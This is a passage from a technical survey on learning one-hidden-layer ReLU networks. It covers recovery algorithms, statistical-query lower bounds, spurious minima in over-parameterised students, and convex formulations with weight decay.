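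The experiment with the estimated score function was in two dimensions, with teacher neurons along the axes and inputs drawn from a Gaussian mixture centred at $(1,1)$ and $(-1,-1)$. Here $t_i=1$ for both neurons, so both $\omega_i$ are zero and the exact objective contains no information about the teacher. The reported success must therefore have another cause, possibly bias in the estimator, which used polynomials of degree 2 to save computation.

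For Gaussian mixtures and a more conventional training loss, Li, Zhang and Wang (2022) proved in *Learning and generalization of one-hidden-layer neural networks, going beyond standard Gaussian data* that training converges at a geometric rate to a critical point with a guaranteed generalisation error. They also worked out how the mixture affects the number of examples needed.

### Symmetric inputs and several outputs

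Ge, Kuditipudi and colleagues (2018), in *Learning Two-layer Neural Networks with Symmetric Inputs*, found a method that doesn't need the density. They assume only that $x$ and $-x$ are equally likely. One can enforce this by adding the negative of every input to the data set, if somebody can label the new inputs.

Symmetry helps because $\mathrm{ReLU}(z)-\mathrm{ReLU}(-z)=z$. Averaging over $x$ and $-x$ therefore removes the nonlinearity:

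$$\mathbb E\big[\mathrm{ReLU}(b\cdot x)\,x\big]=\tfrac12\,\mathbb E[xx^\top]\,b.$$

To learn a single neuron, it is enough to run a linear regression and double the result.

For $m$ neurons, the method needs at least $m$ outputs. Suppose there are exactly $m$ outputs and $y=A^*\,\mathrm{ReLU}(B^*x)$, where $A^*$ is invertible. If $u$ is a row of the inverse of $A^*$, then $u\cdot y$ is the output of one neuron, and regression gives that neuron's weight vector. The difficulty is finding these rows without knowing $A^*$.

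Ge, Kuditipudi and colleagues use a test that only single neurons pass. If $\hat y=\mathrm{ReLU}(b\cdot x)$, its best linear predictor is $\ell(x)=\tfrac12b\cdot x$, and $\hat y^2=2\hat y\,\ell(x)$ for every input. So

$$2\,\mathbb E\big[\hat y\,\ell(x)\,xx^\top\big]-\mathbb E\big[\hat y^2\,xx^\top\big]=0.$$

If $\hat y$ mixes several neurons with coefficients $c_i$, the left side becomes $\sum_{i<j}c_ic_jN_{ij}$. Here $N_{ij}$ is the average over all inputs of $(b_i^*\cdot x)(b_j^*\cdot x)\,xx^\top$, with this term set to zero unless $b_i^*\cdot x$ and $b_j^*\cdot x$ have opposite signs. When the matrices $N_{ij}$ are linearly independent, the sum is zero only if every product $c_ic_j$ is zero, so $\hat y$ contains at most one neuron.

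The test gives quadratic equations in $u$, which are hard to solve in general. But they are linear in the products $u_iu_j$, so linear algebra finds the space spanned by the matrices $uu^\top$ for the correct solutions $u$. If $X$ and $Y$ are two random matrices from this space, the eigenvectors of $XY^{-1}$ are the vectors $u$.

The method recovers both weight matrices, up to scaling and the order of the neurons, from a number of examples polynomial in $d$ and $1/\varepsilon$. The matrices involved must be far from rank-deficient, but the output weights can have either sign. In simulations with 10 and 32 neurons, a few times as many examples as parameters were enough. The main limitation is the requirement on the outputs, which a network with one output satisfies only if it has one neuron. The method therefore cannot replace $G$ in the setting Ge, Lee and Ma designed it for.

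### What the lower bounds cover

Networks with output weights of both signs can be hard to learn even when the inputs are Gaussian and there is a single output. Diakonikolas, Kontonis and colleagues proved this in 2020, and Goel, Gollakota and colleagues proved it independently the same year in *Superpolynomial Lower Bounds for Learning One-Layer Neural Networks using Gradient Descent*.

Their bounds apply to algorithms that use the labels only through *correlational statistical queries*. In such a query, the algorithm chooses a bounded function $q(x)$ and receives the average $\mathbb E[y\,q(x)]$ with an error of up to $\tau$. Estimating the average to this accuracy takes about $1/\tau^2$ examples.

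Gradient descent on the squared population loss fits this description. The gradient of $\mathbb E[(\hat y-y)^2]$ is

$$2\,\mathbb E[\hat y\,\nabla\hat y]-2\,\mathbb E[y\,\nabla\hat y].$$

The first term doesn't involve the labels, and the second consists of correlational queries. This is true for any student, so the bounds also apply to students with many extra neurons. The bounds apply to $G$ as well, because $G$ depends on the labels only through averages of $y$ times a polynomial in $x$. Any other objective built from such averages has the same limits, even if its landscape is good.

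Stochastic gradient descent is formally outside the class because it uses individual examples. Goel and colleagues explain that a similar bound for it is unlikely soon because, with a suitable network, it can simulate any polynomial-time learning algorithm. An unconditional lower bound would therefore prove that P and NP are different.

### Networks that hide their teacher

Goel and colleagues choose a set $S$ of $k$ input coordinates, which the learner doesn't know. The teacher has $m=2^k$ neurons, one for each pattern $w$ of $k$ signs, and its output weights are the products of those signs:

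$$f_S(x)=\sum_{w\in\{-1,1\}^k}\Big(\prod_jw_j\Big)\,\mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\frac{w\cdot x_S}{\sqrt k}\Big).$$

With $k=2$, for example, this is $(|x_1+x_2|-|x_1-x_2|)/\sqrt2$. Changing the sign of any coordinate in $S$ changes the sign of $f_S$. If $T$ is a different set of the same size, some coordinate is in $S$ but not in $T$, and changing its sign changes the sign of $f_S$ but does not change $f_T$. The product $f_Sf_T$ therefore averages to zero.

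This gives $\binom dk$ possible teachers, mutually uncorrelated. For a query function $q$ of norm at most 1, the squared correlations with all the teachers sum to at most $\|f_S\|^2$, so at most $\|f_S\|^2/\tau^2$ teachers can have a correlation above $\tau$. An answer of zero rules out only these few. Goel and colleagues conclude that learning takes at least $d^{\Omega(\log m)}$ queries, unless the answers are more accurate than about $d^{-\Omega(\log m)}$. Here $\Omega$ means that the exponent grows at least in proportion to $\log m$.

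Diakonikolas, Kontonis and colleagues raised the exponent to $\Omega(m)$ by hiding a two-dimensional pattern in an unknown plane. As an example of such a pattern, take twelve unit vectors spaced 30° apart around a circle, with output weights alternating between 1 and $-1$. The network's output is not zero (its root mean square is about 0.22), but

$$\sum_i a_i^*\,b_i^{*\otimes j}=0\qquad\text{for every order } j<6.$$

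The labels are therefore uncorrelated with every polynomial of degree below 6. For this teacher, the data-dependent terms of $G$ vanish, leaving only the length penalty.

In general, $2k$ neurons can cancel all orders below $k$. Two random planes in $d$ dimensions are nearly perpendicular, with cosines of order $1/\sqrt d$, so networks defined on them have a correlation of order $d^{-k/2}$. To reach an error below some constant, a query algorithm needs either answers accurate to $d^{-\Omega(m)}$ or exponentially many queries.

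Both constructions violate both conditions on the weights. They use negative output weights, and they put more weight vectors into a subspace than it has dimensions. Either condition alone would prevent the cancellation:

- With positive output weights, $\sum_ia_i^*(b_i^*\cdot v)^2$ is positive for every $v$ that isn't perpendicular to all the teacher's vectors.
- With linearly independent weight vectors, the tensors $b_i^{*\otimes j}$ are also linearly independent, so no combination with nonzero weights can vanish.

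The lower bounds thus rule out dropping both conditions at once, at least for this class of algorithms.

### Negative output weights with independent vectors

If the weight vectors are linearly independent, negative output weights spoil the landscape of $G$ but do not make recovery hard. Suppose $m=d$. Estimate the order-4 tensor from the data and take its inner product with a random vector $u$ in two of its four indices. The result is the matrix

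$$M(u)=\sum_ia_i^*\,(b_i^*\cdot u)^2\,b_i^*b_i^{*\top}.$$

For a second random vector $u'$, the eigenvectors of $M(u)M(u')^{-1}$ are the teacher's vectors $b_i^*$, with eigenvalues $(b_i^*\cdot u)^2/(b_i^*\cdot u')^2$. The output weights cancel, so their signs don't matter. The order-2 data then give the output weights, and the order-1 data show which way each vector points. The recovery problem therefore doesn't require positive output weights, although $G$ does. *Learning Positive Linear Combinations of ReLUs in Fully Polynomial Time* (Diakonikolas, Diakonikolas and colleagues, 2026) also lists a 2021 tensor method that handles biases and output weights of both signs.

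Such methods become less efficient as the condition number of the weight matrix, the ratio of its largest singular value to its smallest, grows. Query algorithms cannot avoid some loss of efficiency of this kind when the output weights have both signs. Tilting the twelve vectors in the example slightly out of their plane makes them linearly independent but hardly changes the labels, which remain almost as uninformative as before.

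### Positive output weights with dependent vectors

Without linear independence, full recovery can be impossible even with unlimited data. Take three unit vectors in a plane at 120° to one another, with output weights 1. They add up to zero, so the linear half of the network vanishes and

$$\sum_{i=1}^3\mathrm{ReLU}(b_i^*\cdot x)=\tfrac12\sum_{i=1}^3|b_i^*\cdot x|.$$

Reversing all three vectors gives exactly the same function. No algorithm can tell the two teachers apart.

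Weight vectors that are close together also cause problems. Suppose two teacher neurons with output weights 1 have unit weight vectors at an angle $\theta$. Replacing them with one neuron whose weight vector is their sum gives a mean squared error of $(\theta-\sin\theta)/\pi$. At 10° this is about 0.0003, while the mean square of the labels is about 2. Detecting that there are two neurons therefore requires very accurate data.

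The alternative is to ask only for accurate predictions, which theorists call *PAC learning*. A polynomial number of examples is enough for this without any condition on the weight vectors, so the open question was how much computation it takes. Diakonikolas, Kontonis and colleagues gave the first efficient algorithm for a small number of neurons. It estimates the matrix

$$\mathbb E\big[y\,(xx^\top-I)\big]=\frac{1}{\sqrt{2\pi}}\sum_ia_i^*\,b_i^*b_i^{*\top}.$$

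Since the output weights are positive, the neurons' contributions don't cancel, and the top $m$ eigenvectors span a subspace close to every weight vector that noticeably affects the output. The algorithm then tries a fine grid of networks whose weight vectors lie in that subspace. This takes time $\mathrm{poly}(d/\varepsilon)+(m/\varepsilon)^{O(m^2)}$, which is polynomial in $d$ only for $m$ up to roughly $\sqrt{\log d}$, or about 4 when the input has a million dimensions.

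Diakonikolas and Kane later reduced the second term to $(m/\varepsilon)^{O(\log^2m)}$, and in 2025 they found an algorithm that is polynomial in $d$ and $m$ but exponential in a power of $1/\varepsilon$. In October 2026, Diakonikolas, Diakonikolas and colleagues gave an algorithm that is polynomial in $d$, $m$ and $1/\varepsilon$. Zheng (2026) obtained the same kind of result in *Polynomial Learning of Positive ReLU Networks under Gaussian Inputs*.

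The algorithm of Diakonikolas, Diakonikolas and colleagues starts by subtracting the best linear fit from the labels, which leaves $\tfrac12\sum_ia_i^*|b_i^*\cdot x|$. It then proceeds as follows:

1. *Find rough directions.* It uses an even order $2p+2$ much higher than 4 and contracts that tensor with a random vector $u$ to get $\sum_ia_i^*|b_i^*\cdot u|^{2p}\,b_i^*b_i^{*\top}$. The high power exaggerates small differences. If one teacher vector has twice the overlap with $u$ that another has, then at $p=10$ its term is a million times larger, for equal output weights. The top eigenvector then lies close to that teacher vector or to a cluster around it. Many random choices of $u$ give a list that covers all the important vectors.
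2. *Refine them.* For each candidate $v$, it keeps only a suitable random selection of the examples, chosen so that the input's component along $v$ shrinks. The kept examples look like data from a new teacher, whose vectors point almost exactly in the directions in which $v$ needs correcting. Running the rough search on them reduces the angle to the true vector by a constant factor.
3. *Discard the rest.* It uses another high-order average to test whether a candidate is near any teacher vector, and merges candidates that are close together, so that at most $m$ remain.
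4. *Fit the output.* After about $\log(m/\varepsilon)$ rounds, it fits a linear combination of the functions $|v_j\cdot x|$ by regression and adds the linear part back.

Earlier methods were slow because they had to estimate such high orders. With real random vectors $u$, the estimation error grows so fast that the running time is no longer polynomial. Diakonikolas, Diakonikolas and colleagues use complex-valued random vectors, for which the error grows much more slowly.

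These algorithms can also approximately recover the teacher vectors. Zheng proved that if the output weights add up to at most 1, one can find at most $m$ vectors such that every teacher vector with output weight at least $\tau$ is within a distance $r$ of one of them, up to sign. Every vector found is also within $r/3$ of some teacher vector. The resources required are polynomial in $d$, $m$, $1/\tau$ and $1/r$, and mean-zero label noise only multiplies them by one plus the noise variance. This is probably the closest one can get to recovery without a condition on the vectors. Neighbouring neurons may share a single estimate, and the signs of the three vectors at 120° cannot be determined.

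Zheng also covers labels that no positive network fits exactly. The bound then includes the squared error of the best positive network, multiplied by about $m^3$, so the guarantee is useful only if that error is small.

### Dropping both conditions

For output weights of either sign and arbitrary weight vectors, *Learning Narrow One-Hidden-Layer ReLU Networks* (2023) gave the first algorithm that runs in time polynomial in $d$ and $1/\varepsilon$ for any fixed number of neurons. Diakonikolas, Diakonikolas and colleagues report that two papers from 2024 reduced the running time to $(dm/\varepsilon)^{O(m^2)}$ and then to $(dm/\varepsilon)^{O(m)}$. A correlational method could improve the last exponent only by a constant factor, because the lower bound is $d^{\Omega(m)}$.

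Other kinds of algorithm might still do better. The 2020 bounds do not cover algorithms that use products of labels, as the test of Ge, Kuditipudi and colleagues does. Some evidence suggests that no fast general method exists. *On the Hardness of Learning One Hidden Layer Neural Networks* (2024) proves, under standard cryptographic assumptions, that no polynomial-time algorithm learns all one-hidden-layer networks from Gaussian inputs, but its proof uses networks with biases and labels with a little Gaussian noise. *Hardness of Noise-Free Learning for Two-Hidden-Layer Neural Networks* (Chen, Gollakota and colleagues, 2022) proves hardness with exact labels against all statistical query algorithms, but only for networks with a second hidden layer. The question is still open for one-hidden-layer networks without biases or label noise.

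Hardness also depends on the learner having only random examples. A 2021 algorithm that can choose inputs and ask for their labels learns networks with biases and output weights of both signs in polynomial time, given bounds on the weights.

### A good starting point instead of a good landscape

Starting gradient descent close enough to the teacher avoids the spurious minima without removing them. *Recovery Guarantees for One-hidden-layer Neural Networks* (Zhong, Song and colleagues, 2017) computes the starting point by tensor decomposition and then runs gradient descent on the squared loss. For Gaussian inputs and linearly independent weight vectors, the number of examples the method needs is linear in $d$, logarithmic in $1/\varepsilon$, and polynomial in $m$ and the conditioning of the weights.

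The logarithm comes from the second stage. Without label noise, every example has zero error at the teacher's weights, so the noise in the gradient shrinks as the student approaches them. Each fresh batch can then reduce the distance by a constant factor, so about $\log(1/\varepsilon)$ batches are enough. But with the averages in $G$, an accuracy of $\varepsilon$ takes about $1/\varepsilon^2$ examples, because the product $y\,\varphi_4(b,x)$ varies just as much at the solution as elsewhere.

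Their full guarantee requires a smooth activation, such as the squared ReLU. For the ReLU itself, Gao and colleagues cite a 2018 proof that gradient descent on the squared loss recovers the teacher from a good starting point.

Janzamin, Sedghi and Anandkumar (2015) had used tensor decomposition for the whole task in *Beating the Perils of Non-Convexity*. Their method works for any input distribution with a known score function, but Ge and colleagues note that it requires a twice-differentiable activation. Unlike the methods in both papers, $G$ needs no separate decomposition, because plain stochastic gradient descent does everything except the final step for signs and output weights. The two-stage methods, however, need far fewer examples for high accuracy.

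Ordinary gradient descent also has guarantees without a special initialization or objective, but only for restricted teachers like those studied by Tian and by Brutzkus and Globerson. Li and Yuan proved in 2017 that stochastic gradient descent recovers the weights of a fully connected teacher when its weight matrix is known to be close to the identity.

The table compares the main guarantees for networks with one hidden layer. "Independent" means that the teacher's weight vectors are linearly independent. The resources required in those rows also grow with the condition number.

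| Method | Inputs | Conditions on the teacher | What it recovers | Examples needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $G$, Ge and colleagues | Gaussian | Positive output weights, independent | All weights | Polynomial in $d$, $1/\varepsilon$ |
| Score-based objective, Gao and colleagues | Smooth density | All $\omega_i$ of one sign, independent | Weight vectors up to sign | Polynomial if the density is known, otherwise possibly exponential in $d$ |
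| Single-neuron test, Ge, Kuditipudi and colleagues | Symmetric | At least $m$ outputs, full-rank matrices | All weights | Polynomial in $d$, $1/\varepsilon$ |
| Tensor decomposition, Janzamin and colleagues | Known density | Independent, smooth activation | All weights | Polynomial in $d$, $1/\varepsilon$ |
| Tensor start and gradient descent, Zhong and colleagues | Gaussian | Independent, smooth activation | All weights | $d\log(1/\varepsilon)$ times a polynomial in $m$ |
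| Subspace search, Diakonikolas, Kontonis and colleagues | Gaussian | Positive output weights | Predictions | About $d$ times a polynomial in $m/\varepsilon$, but time exponential in $m^2$ |
| High-order moments, Diakonikolas, Diakonikolas and colleagues | Gaussian | Positive output weights | Predictions | Polynomial in $d$, $m$, $1/\varepsilon$ |
| High-order moments, Zheng | Gaussian | Positive output weights | Predictions, and the directions of non-negligible neurons up to sign | Polynomial in $d$, $m$, $1/\varepsilon$ |
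| *Learning Narrow One-Hidden-Layer ReLU Networks* | Gaussian | None, but $m$ fixed | Predictions | Polynomial in $d$, $1/\varepsilon$ for each fixed $m$ |

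## Adding neurons to the trained network

A student is over-parameterised here if it has more neurons than the teacher. Huang and colleagues point out that practitioners usually use the word for a network with more parameters than training examples. That definition doesn't apply to the population loss, which assumes unlimited data, and it also suggests much larger networks. Safran and Shamir found that failure rates fell sharply with just one or two extra neurons.

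### Splitting a neuron

One can place a spurious minimum in a wider network by splitting a student neuron $b$, with output weight 1, into two neurons $\alpha b$ and $(1-\alpha)b$, where $\alpha$ is between 0 and 1. The wider network computes the same function, and the gradient is still zero.

In the wider network, unlike the narrower one, the two copies can move apart, to $\alpha b+\varepsilon u$ and $(1-\alpha)b-\varepsilon u$, where $u$ is a unit vector perpendicular to $b$. The copies still add up to $b$, so the output changes only on inputs where one copy is active and the other is not, which lie close to the boundary $b\cdot x=0$. The output there can only rise, because $\mathrm{ReLU}(p)+\mathrm{ReLU}(q)\ge\mathrm{ReLU}(p+q)$. Separating the copies therefore lowers the loss if the student's output near the boundary is too low, and raises it if the output is too high.

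To make this exact, let $R=\hat y-y$ be the student's error. The second derivative of the loss with respect to $\varepsilon$ is

$$\frac{C(u)}{\alpha(1-\alpha)},\qquad C(u)=\frac{1}{\sqrt{2\pi}\,\|b\|}\;\mathbb E\big[R(x)\,(u\cdot x)^2\;\big|\;b\cdot x=0\big].$$

Before the split, the loss had curvature $\tfrac12+C(u)$ when $b$ moved along $u$. The $\tfrac12$ comes from the change in the neuron's output on the whole half-space where it is active. A minimum could therefore have a negative $C(u)$, as long as it was above $-\tfrac12$. With two copies, the $\tfrac12$ disappears because their changes cancel on that half-space. If $C(u)$ is negative for any $u$, the split point is a saddle for every $\alpha$. If $C(u)$ is positive for every $u$, a strict minimum remains a minimum after the split, but it becomes flat because moving length from one copy to the other does not change the loss.

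At Safran and Shamir's spurious minimum for width 6, $C(u)$ is negative in every direction for the anti-aligned neuron, with a lowest value of about $-0.09$. Splitting this neuron into equal halves gives a saddle with a curvature of about $-0.18$. The other five neurons also have directions with negative $C(u)$, so splitting any of the six creates a direction in which the loss decreases.

### What is proved for orthonormal teachers

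Safran, Yehudai and Shamir (2020), in *The Effects of Mild Over-parameterization on the Optimization Landscape*, turned this into a theorem for orthonormal teachers. If a student with at most $m$ neurons is at a spurious minimum, and the lengths of its weight vectors add up to at most $m$, then at least one neuron gives a saddle when split, whatever the value of $\alpha$.

A ReLU neuron's average output is $\|b\|/\sqrt{2\pi}$, so the condition on the lengths requires that the student's average output not exceed the teacher's. At the width-6 minimum the lengths sum to 5.98, just under the limit. Safran and colleagues could not prove the condition for every minimum, only that the sum is at most $mn$. They therefore tested it by running gradient descent 500 times at each width from 6 to 100, with 100 further runs from very long starting vectors. Every minimum they found met the condition. At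 each of these minima, every neuron had a direction with negative $C(u)$, so any neuron could be chosen for splitting.

Zimmermann and colleagues proved a related result that does not require the condition on lengths or an orthonormal teacher. If the inputs have at least three dimensions and training also adjusts the output weights, a local minimum with an idle neuron, meaning one whose output weight is zero, must have zero loss. Adding an idle neuron to a spurious minimum therefore always makes it possible to lower the loss. If giving the idle neuron a nonzero output weight cannot lower the loss for any direction of its input weights close to the current one, a certain smooth function of that direction is zero on a small patch of the sphere. The function must then be zero on the whole sphere, which is possible only if the student fits the teacher exactly.

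Both results concern points that come from a narrower network. They leave open whether the wider network has spurious minima of its own. Arjevani and Field answered this for some of the symmetric families in *Annihilation of Spurious Minima in Two-Layer ReLU Networks*:

- The minima with all neurons reversed become saddles when the student has one extra neuron. The change is slight, since the lowest eigenvalue of the Hessian tends to only $-0.0075$ as the network grows.
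- The minima with one anti-aligned neuron survive one extra neuron, although they then first appear at $m=8$ instead of $m=6$. With two extra neurons they become saddles, with an eigenvalue of about $-0.12$ or lower in wide networks. The same holds for a family in which nearly all neurons are reversed.

The surviving minima with one anti-aligned neuron are not split points, so they are consistent with Safran and colleagues' finding that every split they tried produced a saddle. In a wide network the loss at these minima is about $0.267/m$, while a split point keeps the original loss of $0.297/m$. (The paper prints these constants ten times too large.) Descent from the saddle may lead to a slightly lower spurious minimum where the copies of the split neuron have separated. With two extra neurons the loss again hardly changes, but the curvature becomes negative in at least $m-2$ directions.

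These conclusions also hold for teachers close enough to an orthonormal one. But they don't cover families of minima with two or more anti-aligned neurons, which Arjevani and Field thought might remain minima after two neurons are added.

### Which minima wider students still reach

Huang and colleagues tested this on a teacher with 17 neurons, using 10,000 random starts for each student width. Students with the same width as the teacher succeeded in 13% of runs. The table shows the outcomes for wider students.

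| Anti-aligned neurons | 18 student neurons | 19 student neurons |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (success) | 59.3% | 99.6% |
| 1 | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | 2.1% | 0.05% |
| 3 | 10.8% | 0.31% |
| 4 | 9.0% | 0% |
| 5 or more, or unclassified | 18.8% | 0.01% |

Two extra neurons almost always suffice at this size, but 36 runs still ended with two or three anti-aligned neurons. At this failure rate, we would expect between three and four failures in Safran and Shamir's 1,000 runs at the same widths, but they saw none. The failed runs support Arjevani and Field's suspicion, though they don't prove on their own that such minima exist.

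Huang and colleagues also placed a matched-width minimum in a wider network by adding an inactive neuron, then perturbed all the weights slightly and resumed training. The matched-width student returned to the minimum, while the wider ones moved away even after very small perturbations. The minima that trap wider students must therefore be new ones that use the extra neuron, which is also how Huang and colleagues describe them.

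Some of their numbers are hard to reconcile. A second table in the paper gives success rates of 64.2% and 77.5% for ordinary gradient descent at the same two widths. The 77.5% is probably not the true rate for 19 neurons, because Safran and Shamir would then have seen more than 200 failures. With 18 neurons, Safran and Shamir's student networks succeeded in more than three quarters of runs, well above either of Huang and colleagues' figures.

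The two papers also disagree about minima with one anti-aligned neuron. Arjevani and Field proved that they exist in wide networks with one extra neuron, but Huang and colleagues found no stable solution of this kind, and none of their runs ended at one. A small region of attraction could explain the runs. The lowest Hessian eigenvalue at these minima is only about 0.004 in the limit of large $m$, so they are close to becoming saddles. At $m=17$ they might be saddles, because the calculation omits terms of order $1/\sqrt m$, which is about 0.24. The papers might also count anti-aligned neurons differently, for example if the extra neuron also points backwards.

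### A minimum that survives at every width

For other teachers, no number of extra neurons removes all the spurious minima. Zimmermann and colleagues gave an example with two input dimensions and three teacher neurons of length one, at angles of 0°, 150° and 240°, each with output weight 1. They proved that every student with three or more neurons has a spurious minimum with positive output weights.

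They first found the minimum for three student neurons. Like Safran and Shamir, they used a computer to certify that a true minimum lies very close to an approximate one, this time with exact fractions and the proof checker Lean. To show that the loss is positive, they considered inputs $(\xi,1)$ with varying $\xi$. The teacher neuron at 0° gives the teacher's output a kink at $\xi=0$. None of the student's neurons has a kink there, so the two networks cannot compute the same function. The loss at the minimum is about 0.0042, which leaves 1.7% of the labels' variance unexplained.

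The table describes this minimum. In two dimensions, a neuron's boundary is a line through the origin that contains two inputs of length one. The fourth column gives the sum of the student's errors at these two inputs, which has the same sign as $C(u)$.

| Student direction | Length | Position relative to the teacher | Error on the boundary | Result of splitting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 319.9° | 1.00 | 40° from the neuron at 0° | −0.15 | Saddle |
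| 190.1° | 1.39 | 40° from the neuron at 150° | −0.32 | Saddle |
| 65.4° | 0.60 | 175° from the neuron at 240° | +0.11 | Flat minimum |

As at the width-6 minimum, one neuron is anti-aligned and the others lean to compensate. But here the student's output is too high on the anti-aligned neuron's boundary. If that neuron is split, separating the copies increases the error, so they stay together. Splitting it into any number of copies therefore gives a spurious minimum at every width.

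Zimmermann and colleagues prove this by merging the copies again. In any network close to the split point, they replace the copies with a single neuron that has their total output weight and average direction. The merged network is close to the three-neuron minimum, so its loss is at least as high as the minimum's. Undoing the merge adds two terms to the loss. One is a square, and the other is nonnegative because the error has positive curvature around the anti-aligned neuron's direction. No network near the split point can therefore have a lower loss than the split point itself.

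This is consistent with the theorem for orthonormal teachers, which guarantees that at least one neuron gives a saddle when split. Here two of the three do, so a wider student has both the saddles and the flat minimum. With orthonormal teachers, every neuron that Safran and colleagues checked gave a saddle, so splitting produced no flat minimum of this kind.

The example also works when the teacher has no more neurons than there are input dimensions. $C(u)$ is also positive for moves out of the plane, so the minima survive if we add input dimensions. Tilting the teacher's vectors slightly out of the plane then makes them linearly independent but changes the curvatures only a little. Linear independence, one of the conditions under which $G$ has a good landscape, therefore does not guarantee that extra neurons remove all the spurious minima of the squared loss.

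The minima in the wider networks are easier to escape than the original one. With four or more neurons, one can move all the length of the anti-aligned neuron onto one copy, turn the other copy, which now has zero length, to 240°, and let it grow. The loss stays constant during the first two steps and falls in the third. Plain gradient descent cannot follow this route because the gradient is zero where the loss is constant. Nobody has measured how often training from a random start ends at these minima. To end there, all the neurons would have to gather in only three directions.

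In two dimensions, Zimmermann and colleagues proved that the student's neurons point in at most $2m$ different directions at any critical point with positive output weights, where $m$ is the number of teacher neurons. With a three-neuron teacher, a student with 100 neurons therefore uses at most six directions at such a point, so some of its neurons must share a direction.

The proof follows the error on the boundary as a function of the direction $\gamma$,

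$$W(\gamma)=\sum_i a_i\,|\sin(\gamma-\theta_i)|-\sum_k a_k^*\,|\sin(\gamma-\theta_k^*)|,$$

where $\theta_i$ and $\theta_k^*$ are the angles of the student's and teacher's neurons, all of length one. Between two neighbouring student directions, the zero gradient forces $W$ either to vanish or to change sign at least twice. To return to zero after being positive, $W$ has to bend downwards, and only a teacher neuron's direction or its opposite can make it do so. There are at most $2m$ such places on the circle, which limits the number of student directions.

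The limit can be reached. In one example, the teacher has three neurons with weight vectors 120° apart and output weights 2. The student has six neurons with output weights 1, whose weight vectors are the three teacher vectors and their negatives. The student fits the teacher exactly, because $2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(z)=\mathrm{ReLU}(z)+\mathrm{ReLU}(-z)+z$ and the three teacher vectors add up to zero.

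### Slower convergence near a solution

Adding neurons makes the loss less well behaved near the correct solution. When the trained network has the same width as an orthonormal teacher, the loss curves upwards in every direction around a solution, so gradient descent converges exponentially fast once it is close. Safran and colleagues proved that adding even one neuron creates points with negative curvature arbitrarily close to every solution where the loss is differentiable.

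Splitting explains this too. Suppose two student neurons together represent the teacher neuron $b_1^*$, and a third points in the same direction as $b_2^*$ but is slightly too short. The output is then too low on part of the pair's boundary, so separating the pair lowers the loss. The loss has negative curvature in that direction, however small the shortfall.

At an exact solution there is no error for the pair to correct, but separating it costs very little. If each of the two neurons is half of a teacher vector of length one and they move apart by $\pm\varepsilon u$, the loss is

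$$L\approx\frac{4}{3\pi}\,\varepsilon^3.$$

Moving a single neuron by $\varepsilon u$ gives a loss of $\tfrac14\varepsilon^2$. With $\varepsilon=0.01$, the pair's loss is about 60 times smaller. The pair's loss is cubic in $\varepsilon$, so its gradient is of order $\varepsilon^2$ and shrinks too fast for the usual proofs of exponential convergence to work. Under gradient descent with very small steps, $\varepsilon$ shrinks like $1/t$ after training time $t$, and the loss shrinks like $1/t^3$.

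Xu and Du (2023), in *Over-Parameterization Exponentially Slows Down Gradient Descent for Learning a Single Neuron*, proved that training does behave this way. Their teacher has one neuron, and their student has two or more, which start from small random weights. The student's neurons first turn towards the teacher while they are still short, then grow exponentially fast until their total length matches the teacher's. The small sideways differences that remain between the neurons disappear slowly, so the loss falls like $1/t^3$ and, with high probability over the random start, no faster. By contrast, a student with one neuron converges exponentially.

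The pair above takes a training time of about 12,000 to reach a loss of $10^{-12}$, while a single neuron takes less than 30. The difference is much smaller for moderate accuracy. The pair reaches a loss of $10^{-4}$ in a time of about 25, so the slowdown matters mainly if one wants the exact weights. Despite this slowdown, Xu and Du proved convergence to the global minimum from a random start, the first such result for this loss with an over-parameterised student.

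For teachers with several neurons, the known guarantee requires a start with low loss. Zhou, Ge and Jin (2021), in *A Local Convergence Theory for Mildly Over-Parameterized Two-Layer Neural Network*, replaced the ReLU by the absolute value and required non-negative output weights. They proved that below a certain loss the gradient satisfies

$$\|\nabla L\|\ge\kappa L,$$

where $\kappa$ depends only on the teacher's size and the lengths of its vectors. Below that threshold, no critical point has positive loss. Gradient descent then reaches a loss of $\varepsilon$ in a number of steps proportional to $1/\varepsilon$, and every student neuron ends up along some teacher neuron, up to sign.

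The threshold is polynomial in $1/m$ and in the smallest angle between teacher neurons. It does not depend on the student's width, so the result rules out spurious minima with very low loss for students of every width. Zhou, Ge and Jin chose the absolute value because a ReLU student can reach zero loss with neurons that match no teacher neuron, as the six-neuron example shows.

Finding a starting point below the threshold takes the most computation. If the student's directions are random, the number of neurons required grows exponentially with the input dimension $d$. If one first estimates the subspace that contains the teacher's vectors, the number grows exponentially with $m$ instead. The procedure takes polynomial time when $d$ is fixed, or when $m$ is at most about $\log d/\log\log d$.

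### Finite data and weight decay

When the data set is finite, the other meaning of over-parameterisation becomes useful. Suppose there are $N$ examples, with the inputs as the rows of a matrix $X$ and the labels in a vector $y$. Training with weight decay minimises

$$\tfrac12\Big\|\sum_i a_i\,\mathrm{ReLU}(Xb_i)-y\Big\|^2+\frac\beta2\sum_i\big(a_i^2+\|b_i\|^2\big).$$

Pilanci and Ergen showed in 2020 that this problem has an equivalent convex form, provided that the network is wide enough. The derivation takes three steps:

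1. Rescaling a neuron so that $|a_i|=\|b_i\|$ leaves its output unchanged and makes its penalty as small as possible, namely $\beta\,|a_i|\,\|b_i\|$.
2. The examples divide the space of weight vectors into cones. Within a cone, a neuron is active on a fixed subset of the examples, so its output on the data is a linear function of its weights.
3. If two neurons lie in the same cone and their output weights have the same sign, one can add them together. The outputs on the data stay the same, and the penalty does not rise, because a sum of vectors is never longer than their total length.

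It is therefore enough to have one vector $u_i$ with positive sign and one vector $v_i$ with negative sign for each cone. If $D_i$ is the diagonal matrix that marks the active examples with 1 and the rest with 0, the problem becomes

$$\min_{u_i,\,v_i\,\in\,\text{cone }i}\ \tfrac12\Big\|\sum_i D_iX(u_i-v_i)-y\Big\|^2+\beta\sum_i\big(\|u_i\|+\|v_i\|\big).$$

This problem is convex, so it has no spurious minima, but it can be very large. In two dimensions, $N$ examples give at most $2N$ cones, whereas 100 examples in ten dimensions can give about four trillion.

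Kim, Mishkin and Pilanci (2025), in *Exploring the loss landscape of regularized neural networks via convex duality*, use the dual of this problem to describe the optimal networks and the other stationary points. For the squared loss, the dual gives a simple test of whether a network is optimal. Each existing neuron must have its best size, and for every unit vector $u$ the remaining error $r=\hat y-y$ must satisfy

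$$|r\cdot\mathrm{ReLU}(Xu)|\le\beta.$$

If the inequality fails for some $u$, a new neuron in that direction would reduce the error by more than its penalty costs.

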